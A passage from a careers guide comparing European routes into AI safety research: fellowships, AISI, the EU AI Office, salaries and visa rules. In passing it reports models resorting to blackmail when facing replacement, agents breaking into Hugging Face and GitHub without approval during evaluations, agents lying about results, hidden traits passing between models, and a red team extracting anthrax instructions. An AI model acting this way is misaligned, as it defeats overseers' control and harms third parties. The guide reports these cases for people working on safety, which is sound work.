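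At the start, Anthropic researchers pitch projects. Fellows choose one and develop it with the mentor who proposed it, aiming for a paper or something else the public can use. They work mainly with open models and public APIs, so they don't get the same access as Anthropic employees.

Fellows have still produced influential work. In a project on "subliminal learning", fellows gave a "teacher" model a preference for owls and had it generate sequences of numbers. They then trained a "student" model on those numbers, and it developed the same preference, although the numbers had nothing to do with owls. Misaligned behaviour also passed from teacher to student, even after careful filtering of the data. The effect occurred only when both came from the same original model. A company that trains new models on the output of old ones could therefore pass on a fault that nobody can see in the data.

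In another project, fellows put 16 leading models from several companies in a simulated office where the models could read and send emails. When the models faced replacement or a conflict with their goals, some resorted to blackmail.

#### Getting in

Applicants to Anthropic's fellowship need to be fluent in Python and available full-time. They don't need a doctorate, a publication or previous experience in machine learning, and past fellows have come from physics, mathematics and cybersecurity. Selection starts with an application and a reference check, followed by technical tests and interviews, then a research discussion. Constellation, a research centre in Berkeley, manages the process.

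The hardest condition for many Europeans is the right to work. In a recent advertisement for the safety track, Anthropic required fellows to have work authorisation in the UK, the US or Canada and to live in that country during the programme, and said it could not sponsor visas. British and Irish citizens can take a place in London without a visa, but Lena would first need one that doesn't depend on an employer, such as the one Britain offers to recent graduates of certain leading universities. Anthropic does sponsor visas for its permanent jobs, so someone in Munich who is already qualified for one may find it easier to move to London than someone who needs the fellowship to become qualified.

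The programme has also broadened. USC Viterbi (2026), an American engineering school, advertises five tracks to its students for the January 2027 cohort: AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems, reinforcement learning, and economics and policy. Reinforcement learning is one of the main ways to make models more capable, so a fellow on that track won't necessarily do any safety research. The deadline for the January cohort was 18 October 2026, but Anthropic accepts applications for later cohorts at any time.

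#### Results

*Anthropic Fellows Program for AI safety research*, an earlier version of the programme's announcement, reported that over 80% of the first cohort had produced papers and more than 40% had joined Anthropic full-time. The current announcement, which covers the programme as a whole, reports that over 65% of fellows have published work from their fellowship and over 35% of those in past cohorts have joined the company to work on safety.

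The fall is less worrying than it looks, because more than 40% of 10 to 15 people is only five to seven people, and recent fellows have had less time to publish. If most of the 200 or so fellows have now finished, 35% would be around 70 new safety staff. That is a lot for a field that had perhaps 600 to 1,200 technical researchers in 2025, and it suggests that the programme has become one of Anthropic's main ways of recruiting safety researchers.

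A job offer from Anthropic is better evidence of ability than most placement figures, because the company has watched the person work for four months. The 35% figure still doesn't show how many fellows would have found similar jobs without the programme, but that hardly matters to someone deciding whether to apply. Fellows have a roughly one-in-three chance of a job that pays £260,000 or more, which is exceptional, even though the rest have to find something else.

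### Other company fellowships

OpenAI's first Safety Fellowship is running now. The pilot lasts from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027 and offers a monthly stipend, mentors, computing support and a workspace in Berkeley (OpenAI, 2026). Fellows can also work remotely, which could suit someone in Europe, although the terms on eligibility and pay were only in the application form. They get API credits but no access to OpenAI's internal systems. Applications closed in May, and OpenAI did not say in the announcement whether there will be a second round.

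Anthropic has two new fellowships with names similar to that of its safety fellowship but different purposes. One is for scientists, and the other is for philosophers, economists and lawyers. Fellows will test how well Claude reasons about their subjects and help to improve it. NDTV's *Anthropic Opens 2 Fellowships Across Science, Engineering, Policy And Law* reports pay of $100,000 to $167,000 for four months, far more than the safety fellowship pays. Both new fellowships require the right to work in the United States.

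Google DeepMind doesn't appear to have its own safety fellowship, but its researchers supervise fellows elsewhere. MATS's *Google DeepMind* describes a London stream whose mentors include Victoria Krakovna, who works on deceptive alignment and AI control. One possible project is to find out why AI agents lie about their results. For someone who wants to join Google DeepMind's safety team, working with one of its members for 12 weeks is probably the closest equivalent to the Anthropic programme.

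Google DeepMind's other schemes are for AI in general. It takes master's students as researchers in Paris and Grenoble, in person only. It also supports paid eight-week placements for students at the University of Cambridge. The Wellcome Sanger Institute, a genomics centre that was recruiting an AI fellow itself, says seven British universities have launched fellowships with Google DeepMind's money.

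### Doctorates with a company

Companies support doctorates in two main ways. In the first, the student stays at a university and the company provides money and perhaps a mentor, as with Google's PhD Fellowship. The fellowship covers many areas of computing, so safety students compete with applicants from other areas. The eligible countries and subjects change from year to year.

In the second, the student divides their time between the university and the company. Under France's Cifre scheme, for example, a company employs the student for three years, a university supervises the thesis, and the state pays the company a subsidy. Denmark has a similar Industrial PhD. In Britain, a student on an Industrial CASE studentship normally keeps a university stipend and spends at least three months with the company, which tops up the stipend.

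These schemes are open to AI safety in principle, but they depend on finding a company that wants three years of research on the subject. Most firms with a local research laboratory would rather fund research that improves their products. A student who finds a willing company should agree with it in advance on who owns the results and how long it can delay a paper, because a thesis that the student can't publish is of little use for an academic career. It also helps to have a university supervisor who would take over the project if the company lost interest.

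### What company researchers gain

Staff at a frontier lab can study models that nobody outside has seen, including unfinished versions from the middle of training. Apollo Research argues that this access is essential for testing and that outside testers need the same access as employees. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a website where people share AI models. Apollo Research says the problem arose much earlier in development, so testing only the final version of a model could not have caught it.

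Apollo Research has an interest in this conclusion, since it would like to be the outside tester. But OpenAI seems to accept at least part of the argument. In November, Apollo announced a four-month pilot in which six evaluators work with OpenAI, covering training, testing and the company's internal use of its models, and publish their findings. If other companies follow, employees will lose some of their advantage. Apollo's staff already have one advantage over employees, because they can compare models from several competing labs.

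Company researchers can also get their methods used more directly than university researchers, who depend on someone at a company reading their papers. Google DeepMind's safety team works with the people who build Gemini and advises senior management. OpenAI expects its alignment scientists to publish and to put promising techniques into the models it releases.

Computing power also attracts safety researchers to companies, but safety teams have to compete for it with other teams. In July 2023 OpenAI promised its new Superalignment team 20% of the computing power it had secured. The team was working on how to control AI systems more capable than people. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned in May 2024 and said publicly that it had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. He moved to Anthropic, where he now mentors fellows.

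### What they give up

Researchers may also have little control over what they study. OpenAI, for example, dissolved its Superalignment team less than a year after creating it. The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* notes that the company announced its fellowship for outside researchers hours after a New Yorker investigation reported the end of that team and another that had studied how ready the world was for more advanced AI.

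Anthropic openly expects its researchers to work on shared priorities. It describes itself in job advertisements as "a single cohesive team on just a few large-scale research efforts", and contrasts this with work on smaller, more specific puzzles. A researcher who agrees with the company's priorities may find this liberating, because hundreds of colleagues are working towards the same goal. A researcher with an unfashionable idea about alignment would do better with an ERC grant, if they can win one.

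Independent laboratories also set research priorities. Apollo told applicants for its scheming team that it was not hiring for interpretability. An organisation with a few dozen staff has to limit what it studies, but its researchers probably have more say in that choice than they would at Google.

Companies can also delay or prevent publication. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its internal review and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. According to the newspaper's sources, the company had stopped researchers from publishing a paper about weaknesses in OpenAI's ChatGPT, partly because it might have looked like retaliation. A person close to Google DeepMind said the company doesn't block papers on security flaws, but gives other companies time to fix them first. The rules may have changed since then.

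Such publication rules may restrict safety researchers less than colleagues who make models more capable, because safety results are less valuable to competitors. Google DeepMind let its safety team publish mostly negative results on sparse autoencoders. Anthropic published the blackmail study even though its own models were among those that misbehaved. But published papers are a biased sample, and outsiders can't count the ones that companies held back.

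Some restrictions have continued after employees left. In May 2024 Vox revealed that people leaving OpenAI had to sign an agreement never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the requirement and released most former employees from it. When shares are a large part of the pay, the terms on leaving are worth reading as carefully as the salary.

Fellows mostly use public models and their main task is to produce something public, so they have fewer secrets to keep than permanent staff and less access to the most important models.

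## What research jobs do government bodies offer?

The two main government employers of technical AI safety researchers are AISI in London and the European Commission's AI Office in Brussels. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, who mostly earn between £65,000 and £145,000 a year and publish much of their research. The AI Office's safety unit has roughly 40 people, whose main job is to enforce the EU's AI Act. AISI had no technical vacancies in November 2026. The Commission hopes to fill about 40 enforcement posts during 2027, but some are for lawyers and administrators, and all depend on the budget.

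### AISI's staff and budget

AISI is part of the British government, but much of it works like a research laboratory. According to AISI's *About*, its researchers study whether AI systems can help with cyber attacks, how well safeguards prevent misuse, and how to control systems that may be misaligned. Others work on alignment, AI's influence over people's opinions, and whether models can copy themselves or do AI research without help. Another team covers chemical and biological risks.

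AISI has at least twice the 50 technical staff listed in the 2025 spreadsheet. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) puts the whole institute at roughly 100 employees, but that figure probably covers only technical staff. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO* describes AISI's growth "from dozens to hundreds of staff" over two years.

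The institute has £66 million a year, some of which goes to outside researchers as grants. Its American counterpart will receive about $10 million this year. The Straits Times reported that the British government promised an extra £120 million in October. That equals nearly two years of AISI's present budget, so large cuts look unlikely for now. AISI also has priority access to the government's supercomputers, which is probably how Geodesic Research could get time on Isambard-AI through it.

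### Pay

AISI pays its researchers roughly twice the base salary for their civil service grade, because it adds a "technical talent allowance". The allowance is ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like. In AISI's 2025 job advertisements, the lowest salary of £65,000 consisted of a base of about £36,000 and an allowance of about £29,000. The highest, £145,000, consisted of a base of about £69,000 and an allowance of about £76,000.

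AISI also contributes 28.97% of the base salary to a pension, according to AISI's *Careers*. That is worth about £10,000 a year at the bottom of the range and £20,000 at the top.

These salaries are close to Apollo Research's but far below those of the frontier labs. Anthropic's minimum salary for alignment research in London is £260,000, nearly 80% more than AISI's maximum for anyone below its senior leaders. The New York Times reports that many AISI staff turned down multimillion-dollar offers from companies, and that some describe their time there as a "tour of duty", which suggests that they don't expect to stay for a whole career.

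### Getting hired

Applicants for technical jobs send a CV and a short statement, then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or a take-home coding test. Two to four interviews follow, including one with AISI's leaders.

AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas. Security vetting is a bigger obstacle for foreigners. Not every job needs it, but the two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest, Developed Vetting, usually requires ten. Lena, the hypothetical doctoral student in Munich, could apply for an alignment post without vetting. She could not have taken the chemical and biological risks post that AISI advertised in 2025 as *Research Scientist*, because it required Developed Vetting and was open only to certain nationalities.

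Peter Wallich, a former AISI adviser, says in GovInsider's *Building resilience against evolving AI risks within the UK government* that the British government's rigid promotion rules frustrate technical staff. He adds that slow, restrictive vetting can stop experts from sharing what they know in classified meetings, and he thinks that hiding applicants' names and using standard interview panels can make unusual technical talent harder to spot. AISI has partly addressed these problems by piloting "Class Approvals", which let it hire specialists faster while keeping the usual interview standards.

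### A study of models that anyone can download

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* is a good example of what its researchers produce. They tested the hacking skills of leading open and closed models to estimate how many months the best open ones lag behind. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, two open Chinese models, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

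The size of the gap matters because a company can restrict access to a closed model but can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. If a closed model released in January can break into a common type of network, and the gap holds, a downloadable model with similar skills will appear between May and August. The owners of those networks have roughly until then to fix them. The estimate covers only hacking skills, and the gap may be different in other areas, such as biology.

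A university group could repeat part of this study by downloading the open models and using API credits to test the closed ones. But safeguards like those on Anthropic's Fable 5 would block many of the hacking tasks.

### Why some experiments are easier at AISI

AISI's greatest advantage is that companies let it test models before release. In April 2026, Anthropic announced a model called Mythos but withheld it from the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive it for safety testing, and it published its findings six days after the announcement. A university group would have had to wait for access and might never have received it.

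Equipment is another advantage. Kahn (2026), in *A troubling rogue AI incident shows why the U.K. AI Security Institute*, describes AISI as one of the few organisations with several cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where models can practise attacks. One AISI test is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI have completed it much faster.

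Long tests like this can reveal progress that short ones miss. Suppose, as a simplification, that a model gets only one attempt and has the same, independent chance of success at each step. A model with a 95% chance per step would complete all 32 steps 19% of the time (0.95³²), while one with a 99% chance would do so 72% of the time. On a test of single steps, their scores would differ by only about four percentage points.

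Some experiments also need people who can judge dangerous answers. AISI's red team recently used an algorithm to send a chatbot thousands of prompts until it gave instructions for making anthrax. Few computer science departments have experts who could tell whether those instructions would work, or a secure place to store them.

However, AISI's access depends on companies' consent, because the institute has no regulatory power. AISI advertises "privileged access" to how companies develop their models, but The New York Times reports that the institute's researchers don't receive information about how the leading models are trained. Both could be true if companies share only selected details. AISI also keeps a lot of its research private, sharing it with certain government agencies and companies, so a researcher there can't count on publishing everything.

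### The August incident

According to Inside AI Policy's *Harvard’s Schneier Praises UK AISI’s Evaluation of Frontier AI’s Cyber Capabilities* (2026), an AISI report of 4 August disclosed unauthorised access to GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, during AISI's evaluation of models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Without AISI's approval, Mythos 5 had pursued a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that a target relies on.

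Kahn argues that the incident is one reason AISI needs far more outside scrutiny. In response, AISI said it would change its evaluation procedures. In October, according to AISI's *Blog*, it published an investigation into why the model had behaved that way. The security expert Bruce Schneier was fairly reassured and called AISI "a good group". The incident also helps explain why a university might not want to host such a test.

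### Changes of name, department and leadership

When the government replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the institute's name in February 2025, it also said that AISI would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* warned that superficial checks in the name of security could lead to AI systems being declared safe too early. DSIT, the department then responsible for AISI, replied in its *Letter AI Security Institute* that future risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them. AISI has since kept its alignment and control research, so the change seems to have had little effect on alignment researchers, though researchers who study bias had more reason to worry.

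In July 2026, the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, broke up that department and moved AISI to the Cabinet Office, as the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes* explains. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, objected that such a reorganisation takes 12 months, long enough for three generations of frontier models. The government replied that AI now has a dedicated minister who attends Cabinet, according to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*. The move could help AISI by bringing it closer to the prime minister.

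AISI's leaders have changed too. Henry de Zoete, who helped set up the institute, became director in August, and the interim director, Adam Beaumont, returned to the intelligence agency GCHQ (UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026)). Jade Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September for personal reasons but stayed on as vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). Geoffrey Irving was chief scientist in June, but by November AISI was describing him as a former holder of the post. Anyone with an offer from AISI may therefore want to ask who now sets its research priorities.

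It is less clear whether AISI is losing many researchers to companies. Higher pay at companies gives them a reason to leave, but several who left went to other kinds of employers. Wallich went to Constellation, the research centre that manages the Anthropic fellowship, and a senior strategist became head of the Cooperative AI Foundation. Friederike Grosse-Holz joined the EU AI Office.

### The EU AI Office

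The European Commission's AI Office has six units. The AI Safety unit (A.3) supervises the most capable general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. Its main concerns are chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, loss of control over AI, cyber attacks and large-scale manipulation.

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand documents from the companies that make these models, require access to the models and evaluate them (Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026)). It can also order a company to restrict or withdraw a model, according to tportal's *Bruxelles povlači kočnicu najmoćnijim tvrtkama*, a Croatian report based on one by Politico. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover.

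The AI Office hires researchers as "technology specialists". According to the European Commission's *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026), they may develop benchmarks, run evaluations, monitor new risks and investigate possible breaches of the law alongside lawyers. The Commission wants people with experience in areas such as interpretability, alignment, red-teaming and the security of model parameters.

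If the Commission suspected that a company had understated its new model's ability to help hackers, a specialist might read the company's test results, identify any missing tests, and run them on the model. Lawyers would then use the findings to decide whether the company had broken the law. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission has questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, so there is already work of this kind to do.

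### Publishing research or enforcing a law

For many researchers, the most important difference between AISI and the Commission will be what happens to their results. AISI's staff publish papers, including a study in *Science* of how chatbots persuade people, and release software that other groups use. The Commission's list of tasks for technology specialists doesn't mention publishing. An evaluation there may become evidence in a case, and the company and the Commission's lawyers might be the only people outside the team who read it. Researchers who hope to return to a university will probably build a much better publication record at AISI.

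However, a company can't legally refuse a valid request from the AI Office, whereas it can ignore advice from AISI and could stop sharing its models with it. A specialist in Brussels could therefore change a company's behaviour with a report that never becomes public. The Office's new powers are only four months old, so it is too early to know how often that will happen.

### Contracts and pay in Brussels

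The posts planned for 2027 are for contract agents. Their first contract lasts one year, and the Commission can extend it to six years in total. The AI Office has also hired temporary agents, a separate category. One advertisement from the European Commission (2025) for the regulation and compliance unit covered grades from AD5 (the usual entry grade for graduates) to AD12.

Applicants must be EU citizens and have a working knowledge of a second EU language, so Lena would qualify but a British researcher without EU citizenship would not. For the 2027 posts, people had to register in the EU's recruitment database and send an expression of interest by 8 September 2026. When a post becomes vacant, the Commission searches the expressions of interest and may invite the best matches to a multiple-choice test or an interview. Passing does not guarantee a job, so it is risky to resign from another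 one while waiting.

*The AI Office is hiring*, from artificialintelligenceact.eu, gives the clearest pay figures, which are from 2024. A contract agent with two years' experience who moves to Brussels with a partner takes home about €4,180 a month. More than five years' experience raises this to €4,670, and two young children raise it to €6,170. By a rough calculation, AISI's salaries range from about €4,650 to €8,500 a month after tax, before employees' pension contributions. The two employers therefore pay fairly similar amounts at the lower end, especially to people with children, but AISI pays senior specialists much more.

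### Slow hiring at the AI Office

The office has grown more slowly than planned. It recruited 27 technology specialists in two rounds in 2024, according to Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office*. In 2025 it had about 125 staff of all kinds and planned to add 35, but by summer 2026 it had added around 20, for a total of about 145.

Counts of the safety unit's staff range from about 35 to "over 40". Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, gave the higher figure to the European Parliament. AP's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking* (2026) reports that the office is adding 38 people, but these may be the unit's existing staff, since the numbers are so close.

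Critics want a much larger team. Dagens PS's *EU blir världens AI-polis*, a Swedish report, cites the AI researcher Théophile Touzet's estimate that about 35 people supervise the most powerful models and says that more than 150 will probably be necessary. It attributes slow recruitment largely to rigid EU pay scales. Eight think tanks have asked for 160 people by 2030, according to AI Founders' *EU AI Act má 36 úředníků* (2026). Even if the Commission fills all 40 posts in 2027, the safety unit will remain far below that target because it will share them with the regulation and compliance unit.

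Senior posts have also been hard to fill. The office still had no lead scientific adviser in May 2025, despite dozens of applications (Kroet (2025), in *EU Commission still lacking lead scientific advisor on AI*). The safety unit had no permanent head from mid-2024 until January 2026, when the Commission appointed Matthieu Delescluse, a long-serving EU official. He has a doctorate in neuroscience but no direct experience of AI safety.

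Pisonero Hernández reports that, in its defence, the Commission says most of the safety unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, and get help from the EU's cybersecurity agency. Delescluse says that the Commission can make companies use the best available methods to evaluate their models. The office has also attracted some strong researchers despite its pay. The safety unit's first member was Jan Brauner, from Oxford and the research organisation RAND, and Simon Möller came from Google.

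Some critics worry about the unit's priorities as well as its size. Laura Lázaro Cabrera, of the Center for Democracy & Technology, warns the Commission against spending all its enforcement resources on cybersecurity and loss of control. If the Commission follows her advice, it may give more of its technical posts to people who study discrimination or other threats to fundamental rights.

### Other public employers

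The Alan Turing Institute in London, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, also hires researchers. It advertised a job in AI security this year at £45,505 to £51,465, well below AISI's minimum. The post was part of the government's Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a different organisation from LASR Labs. The institute can pay more for some specialists, and has offered £96,000 to £115,000 for a permanent post on language models.

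The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service, has sites in several countries, including Italy and Spain. Its researchers publish studies and advise the AI Office on questions such as how to classify general-purpose models, though much of its AI work is on other subjects, such as the algorithms of large online platforms. It may suit someone who wants to work for the Commission but would rather do research than investigate companies.

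The French government created INESIA, its national institute for AI evaluation and security, in 2025 to coordinate existing bodies, including the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the computer science institute Inria and the national testing laboratory LNE. INESIA is not really a separate employer, so a researcher who wants to work on its projects would normally need a job at one of these bodies.

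## How do the routes compare for a person choosing among them?

Frontier labs pay the most, and a doctorate gives someone starting out the longest period of security. Many people, though, have to rule out some routes because they lack the right to work in the country, before they can compare pay. Anthropic's fellowship pays twice as much per week as LASR Labs', but a graduate in Lyon without the right to work in Britain, the US or Canada can take a place at LASR but not at Anthropic.

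### The routes side by side

The table gives weekly pay, before tax unless noted, converted at $1.33 or €1.15 to the pound. LASR's £15,000 over 13 weeks comes to about £1,150 a week. MATS pays $19,200 over 12 weeks, or $1,600 (about £1,200) a week. A full-time German doctoral salary of €57,100 a year is just under €1,100 (about £950) a week.

| Route | Weekly pay | Length | Share admitted | Compute | Publishing | Who may apply |
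|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | £1,200 plus housing | 12 weeks | 5.7% | Up to £12,000 a month | Normal | Any adult; visa help for the US only |
| LASR Labs | £1,150 | 13 weeks | Unpublished | Unpublished | A paper is the goal | Any nationality; UK visa help |
| Pivotal | £670–£890 | 9 weeks | About 3% | £2,500 or more in one round | Normal | People who can work in London |
| Anthropic Fellows | £2,310 | 4 months | Unpublished | About £11,000 a month | A public result is the goal | People with UK, US or Canadian work rights |
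| UK doctorate | £420, tax-free | 3–4 years | Varies | University or public machines | Free | Graduates; few funded places for foreigners |
| German doctorate, full-time | £950 | Often 4–5 years | 5.7% through ELLIS | University or public machines | Free | Usually people with a master's |
| Alignment Project (closed) | Salary from host | 6–24 months | 7.5% | Part of the grant | Usually free | Employees of a host organisation |
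| ERC Starting Grant | Salary from host or grant | 5 years | 8.8% | Part of the grant | Free | 2–7 years after a doctorate |
| AISI | £1,250–£2,800 | Depends on post | Unpublished | Priority on public supercomputers | Much of it; some stays private | Most nationalities; vetting for some posts |
| EU AI Office | £840 or more after tax | 1 year, renewable up to 6 | Unpublished | Unpublished | Not a listed task | EU citizens |
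| Apollo Research | £1,900–£3,800 | Usually permanent | Unpublished | Generous | Company decides | Any nationality; visa help |
| Anthropic, alignment staff | £5,000–£7,100 | Usually permanent | Unpublished | Very large | Company decides | Any nationality; visa help |

Pensions and tax narrow some of these differences. AISI's pension contributions are worth another £200 to £380 a week. The British doctoral stipend is tax-free, while MATS fellows may owe tax on their stipend in the country where they live, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*.

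Better-paid routes generally allow less freedom to publish. Doctoral students earn the least but can publish almost anything, while staff at frontier labs earn the most but need the company's permission. Fellowships are an exception, because the programmes want their funding to produce papers. Pivotal also lets fellows keep ownership of their research.

### Why the admission rates measure different things

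An ERC Starting Grant is not easier to get than a place at MATS, even though the ERC accepts 8.8% of applicants and MATS 5.7%. Anyone aged 18 or over can apply to MATS, while ERC applicants need a doctorate, at least two years of research after it, a university willing to host them, and a full proposal.

Another difference is that MATS counts people, while the Alignment Project counted proposals, often from whole teams. Most of the unsuccessful proposals were only short expressions of interest.

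Acceptance rates also depend on the stage they are counted from. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 804 of the 2,203 applicants for summer 2026 reached the mentors and 126 received offers. That is 6% of all applicants, but 16% of those who reached the mentors. At the Alignment Project, the equivalent rate for shortlisted proposals was 59%.

An applicant's own chance may differ from the average rate. Pivotal tells applicants not to base their decision mainly on its 3% acceptance rate, and says that a good match with a particular mentor can matter more than their background. Its main form takes most people under an hour, plus 15 to 30 minutes for each mentor, so a plausible candidate loses little by applying.

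Applying to several programmes raises the chance of getting a place. If each application had an independent 5% chance of success, four would give a 19% chance of at least one place (1 − 0.95⁴). The actual chance is lower because the programmes look for similar things, so someone rejected by one is more likely than average to be rejected by the others.

### Weeks without pay

A weekly stipend covers only the weeks of the programme. Someone who finishes LASR Labs on 9 April 2027 and then joins Pivotal would go more than 11 weeks without a stipend if Pivotal again starts at the end of June. The two stipends total £21,000 for 22 weeks of work. With no other income that year, she would have about £400 a week to live on, slightly less than the minimum British doctoral stipend.

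People with savings or parents in London can manage this, but others may have to turn down the second place. Extensions are the best protection. Pivotal granted about 90% of the extensions requested by fellows in its last cohort, and MATS grants over 80%. Neither figure includes fellows who never applied, and MATS requires a mentor's endorsement, so the figures may leave out weaker projects.

### The right to work in Britain

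Before free movement ended in 2020, EU citizens could take up a London fellowship without a visa. Now they need one, and the usual visa for employees, the Skilled Worker visa, requires a sponsoring employer and a minimum salary. Withers' *UK Budget 2026* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives the general minimum as £41,700 in most cases, and the employer must pay the going rate for the occupation if that is higher. AISI's salaries are far above the general minimum. LASR uses a temporary exchange visa because a 13-week stipend isn't a sponsored job.

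Sponsorship is expensive for a small laboratory. EIN, an immigration information service, puts the cost of a five-year work visa at around £10,000, including the employer's charges. The Royal Society's *Summary of visa costs analysis 2025* (2025) puts the cost for a family of four at up to £24,711, even for a doctoral-level job, which exempts the employer from one of those charges.

Two British visas don't require an employer. The Global Talent visa is for people whom an approved body recognises as current or likely future leaders in their field. It costs £766, plus a health surcharge of £1,035 a year, according to the Hindustan Times' *UK to expand research visa route to more than 100 companies*. A five-year visa therefore costs £5,941, which applicants pay upfront. The Royal Society calculates that this is about nine times the average for leading science nations.

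In January the government pledged to refund some of these fees for "select trailblazers" and people joining promising companies (Singh, 2026, *UK to reimburse Global Talent visa fees*). A month later the AI minister promised a dedicated stream for AI specialists, according to City AM's *AI minister promises UK visa fast-track for global talent*. Neither report explains who would qualify, so it is safer to budget for the full amount.

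The High Potential Individual visa suits recent graduates better. It lets people who graduated within the last five years from one of the world's top 100 universities work in Britain for two years, for almost any employer. The government plans to extend the list to 150 universities and raise the annual limit from 8,000 to 12,000 people, probably in 2027. The application costs £880, according to Mondaq's *UK visa and immigration fee changes from 8 April 2026*, and two years of the health surcharge bring the total to £2,950.

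The visa could be worth its cost for Lena, the hypothetical doctoral student in Munich, because it would let her accept an Anthropic fellowship worth about £39,000, which she can't do now. Her university is almost certainly on the list. An equally good graduate from a university in Ljubljana or Bucharest would need a different route.

#### Staying permanently

Most foreign workers in Britain can now apply to settle permanently after five years. The government plans to raise the standard wait to ten years. Macfarlanes' *Earned Settlement* (2026) lists shorter waits of three years for people on Global Talent visas or earning at least £125,141, and five years for those earning at least £50,271. Applicants would have to earn these amounts in most of the years just before they apply.

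For safety researchers, the wait for UK settlement would depend largely on the employer. Anthropic's alignment staff would wait three years, and most AISI staff would wait five. Someone earning £45,505, the bottom of the Alan Turing Institute's advertised salary range, would wait ten. Years on a Student or Graduate visa, including those spent on a doctorate, would no longer count toward settlement, according to Lewis Silkin's *Home Office Sets Out Revised Earned Settlement Framework* (2026). The changes will take effect during 2027, and many details are still missing.

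#### The youth scheme

At a summit in Brussels in November 2026, Britain and the EU agreed in principle on a partial replacement for free movement. EU citizens aged 18 to 31 will be able to work, study or volunteer in Britain for up to three years without a sponsor. Lewis Silkin's *UK-EU Youth Experience Scheme Due To Launch By 2030* (2026) gives a limit of 100,000 people a year in each direction, with places shared among EU countries by population. Participants can't bring dependants, and EU citizens coming to Britain will pay 75% of the health surcharge.

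The planned EU-UK youth exchange would remove the main obstacle for many European applicants to London fellowships, since most are young and need only a few months. But the first participants may not travel until January 2030. The Brussels Times' *EU-UK summit unlocks youth exchange plan and emissions trade breakthrough* reports that the two sides also want to agree within six months on tuition fees for each other's students, which could make British doctorates more accessible.

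### Working in the EU

Someone from India or Britain who wants to do research in Paris or Prague usually applies for an EU researcher permit. A recognised university or institute signs a hosting agreement, which does much of the work of a job offer. Permit fees vary by country but are usually a small fraction of what Britain charges. Researchers can also work in a second EU country for up to 180 days in any 360, which suits projects shared between two laboratories. (Ireland and Denmark have their own rules.)

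After finishing their research, permit holders can stay for at least nine months to look for a job or start a company. In Britain, a sponsored worker who leaves a job has 60 days to find another sponsor. Withers reports that the government will extend this to up to six months, but only for the "highest-skilled". Because the field relies on one-year and two-year grants, those extra months could determine whether a researcher has to leave the country.

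The EU permits are less useful to people on short fellowships because the host must be a recognised research organisation and few of the specialised programmes operate in continental Europe.

### Germany's limit on fixed-term contracts

EU citizens need no permit to work in Germany, but the law limits how long they can stay in temporary academic jobs. Universities and public research institutes can normally employ someone on fixed-term contracts for up to six years before the doctorate and six after. Unused time carries over, so someone who finishes a doctorate in four years has eight left afterwards. Parents get two extra years per child.

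The law was meant to stop universities from keeping people on temporary contracts indefinitely. When the time runs out, the researcher has to leave unless the university offers a permanent post or a contract tied to an outside grant. Permanent posts below professor are scarce, so many leave. Politicians have repeatedly proposed shortening the period after the doctorate, so it is worth checking the current rule before signing a contract.

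For an alignment researcher, the limit makes short grants riskier. A two-year postdoc on somebody else's grant uses up a third of the standard six years. If the grant isn't renewed and the researcher changes topic to find the next job, those two years will have brought them little closer to a permanent post. Companies and most charities can't hire under the academic rules, but they have few alignment research jobs in Germany.

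### Too few mentors and senior posts

Many applicants whom mentors want don't get a place. In summer 2026, MATS mentors ranked 189 applicants, and 63 of them were put on the waiting list. The shortage of places looks worse in theoretical research. MATS made offers to 36 of the 75 ranked applicants who chose the theory track (48%), compared with 73% on the empirical track. Applicants could choose several tracks, so the two groups overlap.

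MATS doesn't say whether mentors' time, housing or money limits how many fellows it takes, but mentors are hard to add quickly. MATS has about five fellows for every four mentors. At that ratio, the 2,000 to 2,500 people who may finish fellowships in 2026 would need 1,600 to 2,000 mentors, which is probably more people than the whole technical field had in 2025. The number of technical mentors needed is smaller than this, because some mentors take part in several cohorts and others work on policy. Even so, fellowships can train newcomers much faster than the field can produce people with ten years' experience.

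The same shortage makes it harder for fellows to find work. A new team needs a leader before it can hire junior staff, and even the EU AI Office took until 2026 to find a permanent head for its safety unit. Engineers who have managed people elsewhere may therefore be valuable even if they haven't published safety papers.

### London and everywhere else

European AI is concentrated in London, and AI safety even more so. Dealroom's *State of AI in Europe* (2026) finds that London start-ups raised $7.1 billion in 2025, about a third of all venture capital invested in European AI. London has close to nine-tenths of Europe's safety researchers, though the count behind that figure misses most universities.

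The short fellowships are also concentrated in and around London. LASR Labs, Pivotal and ARENA share a building there, MATS has its only European office in the city, and ERA is an hour away in Cambridge. *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination*, a 2025 essay by a community organiser in Zurich, calls London Europe's only significant hub.

Other cities have pieces of a hub:

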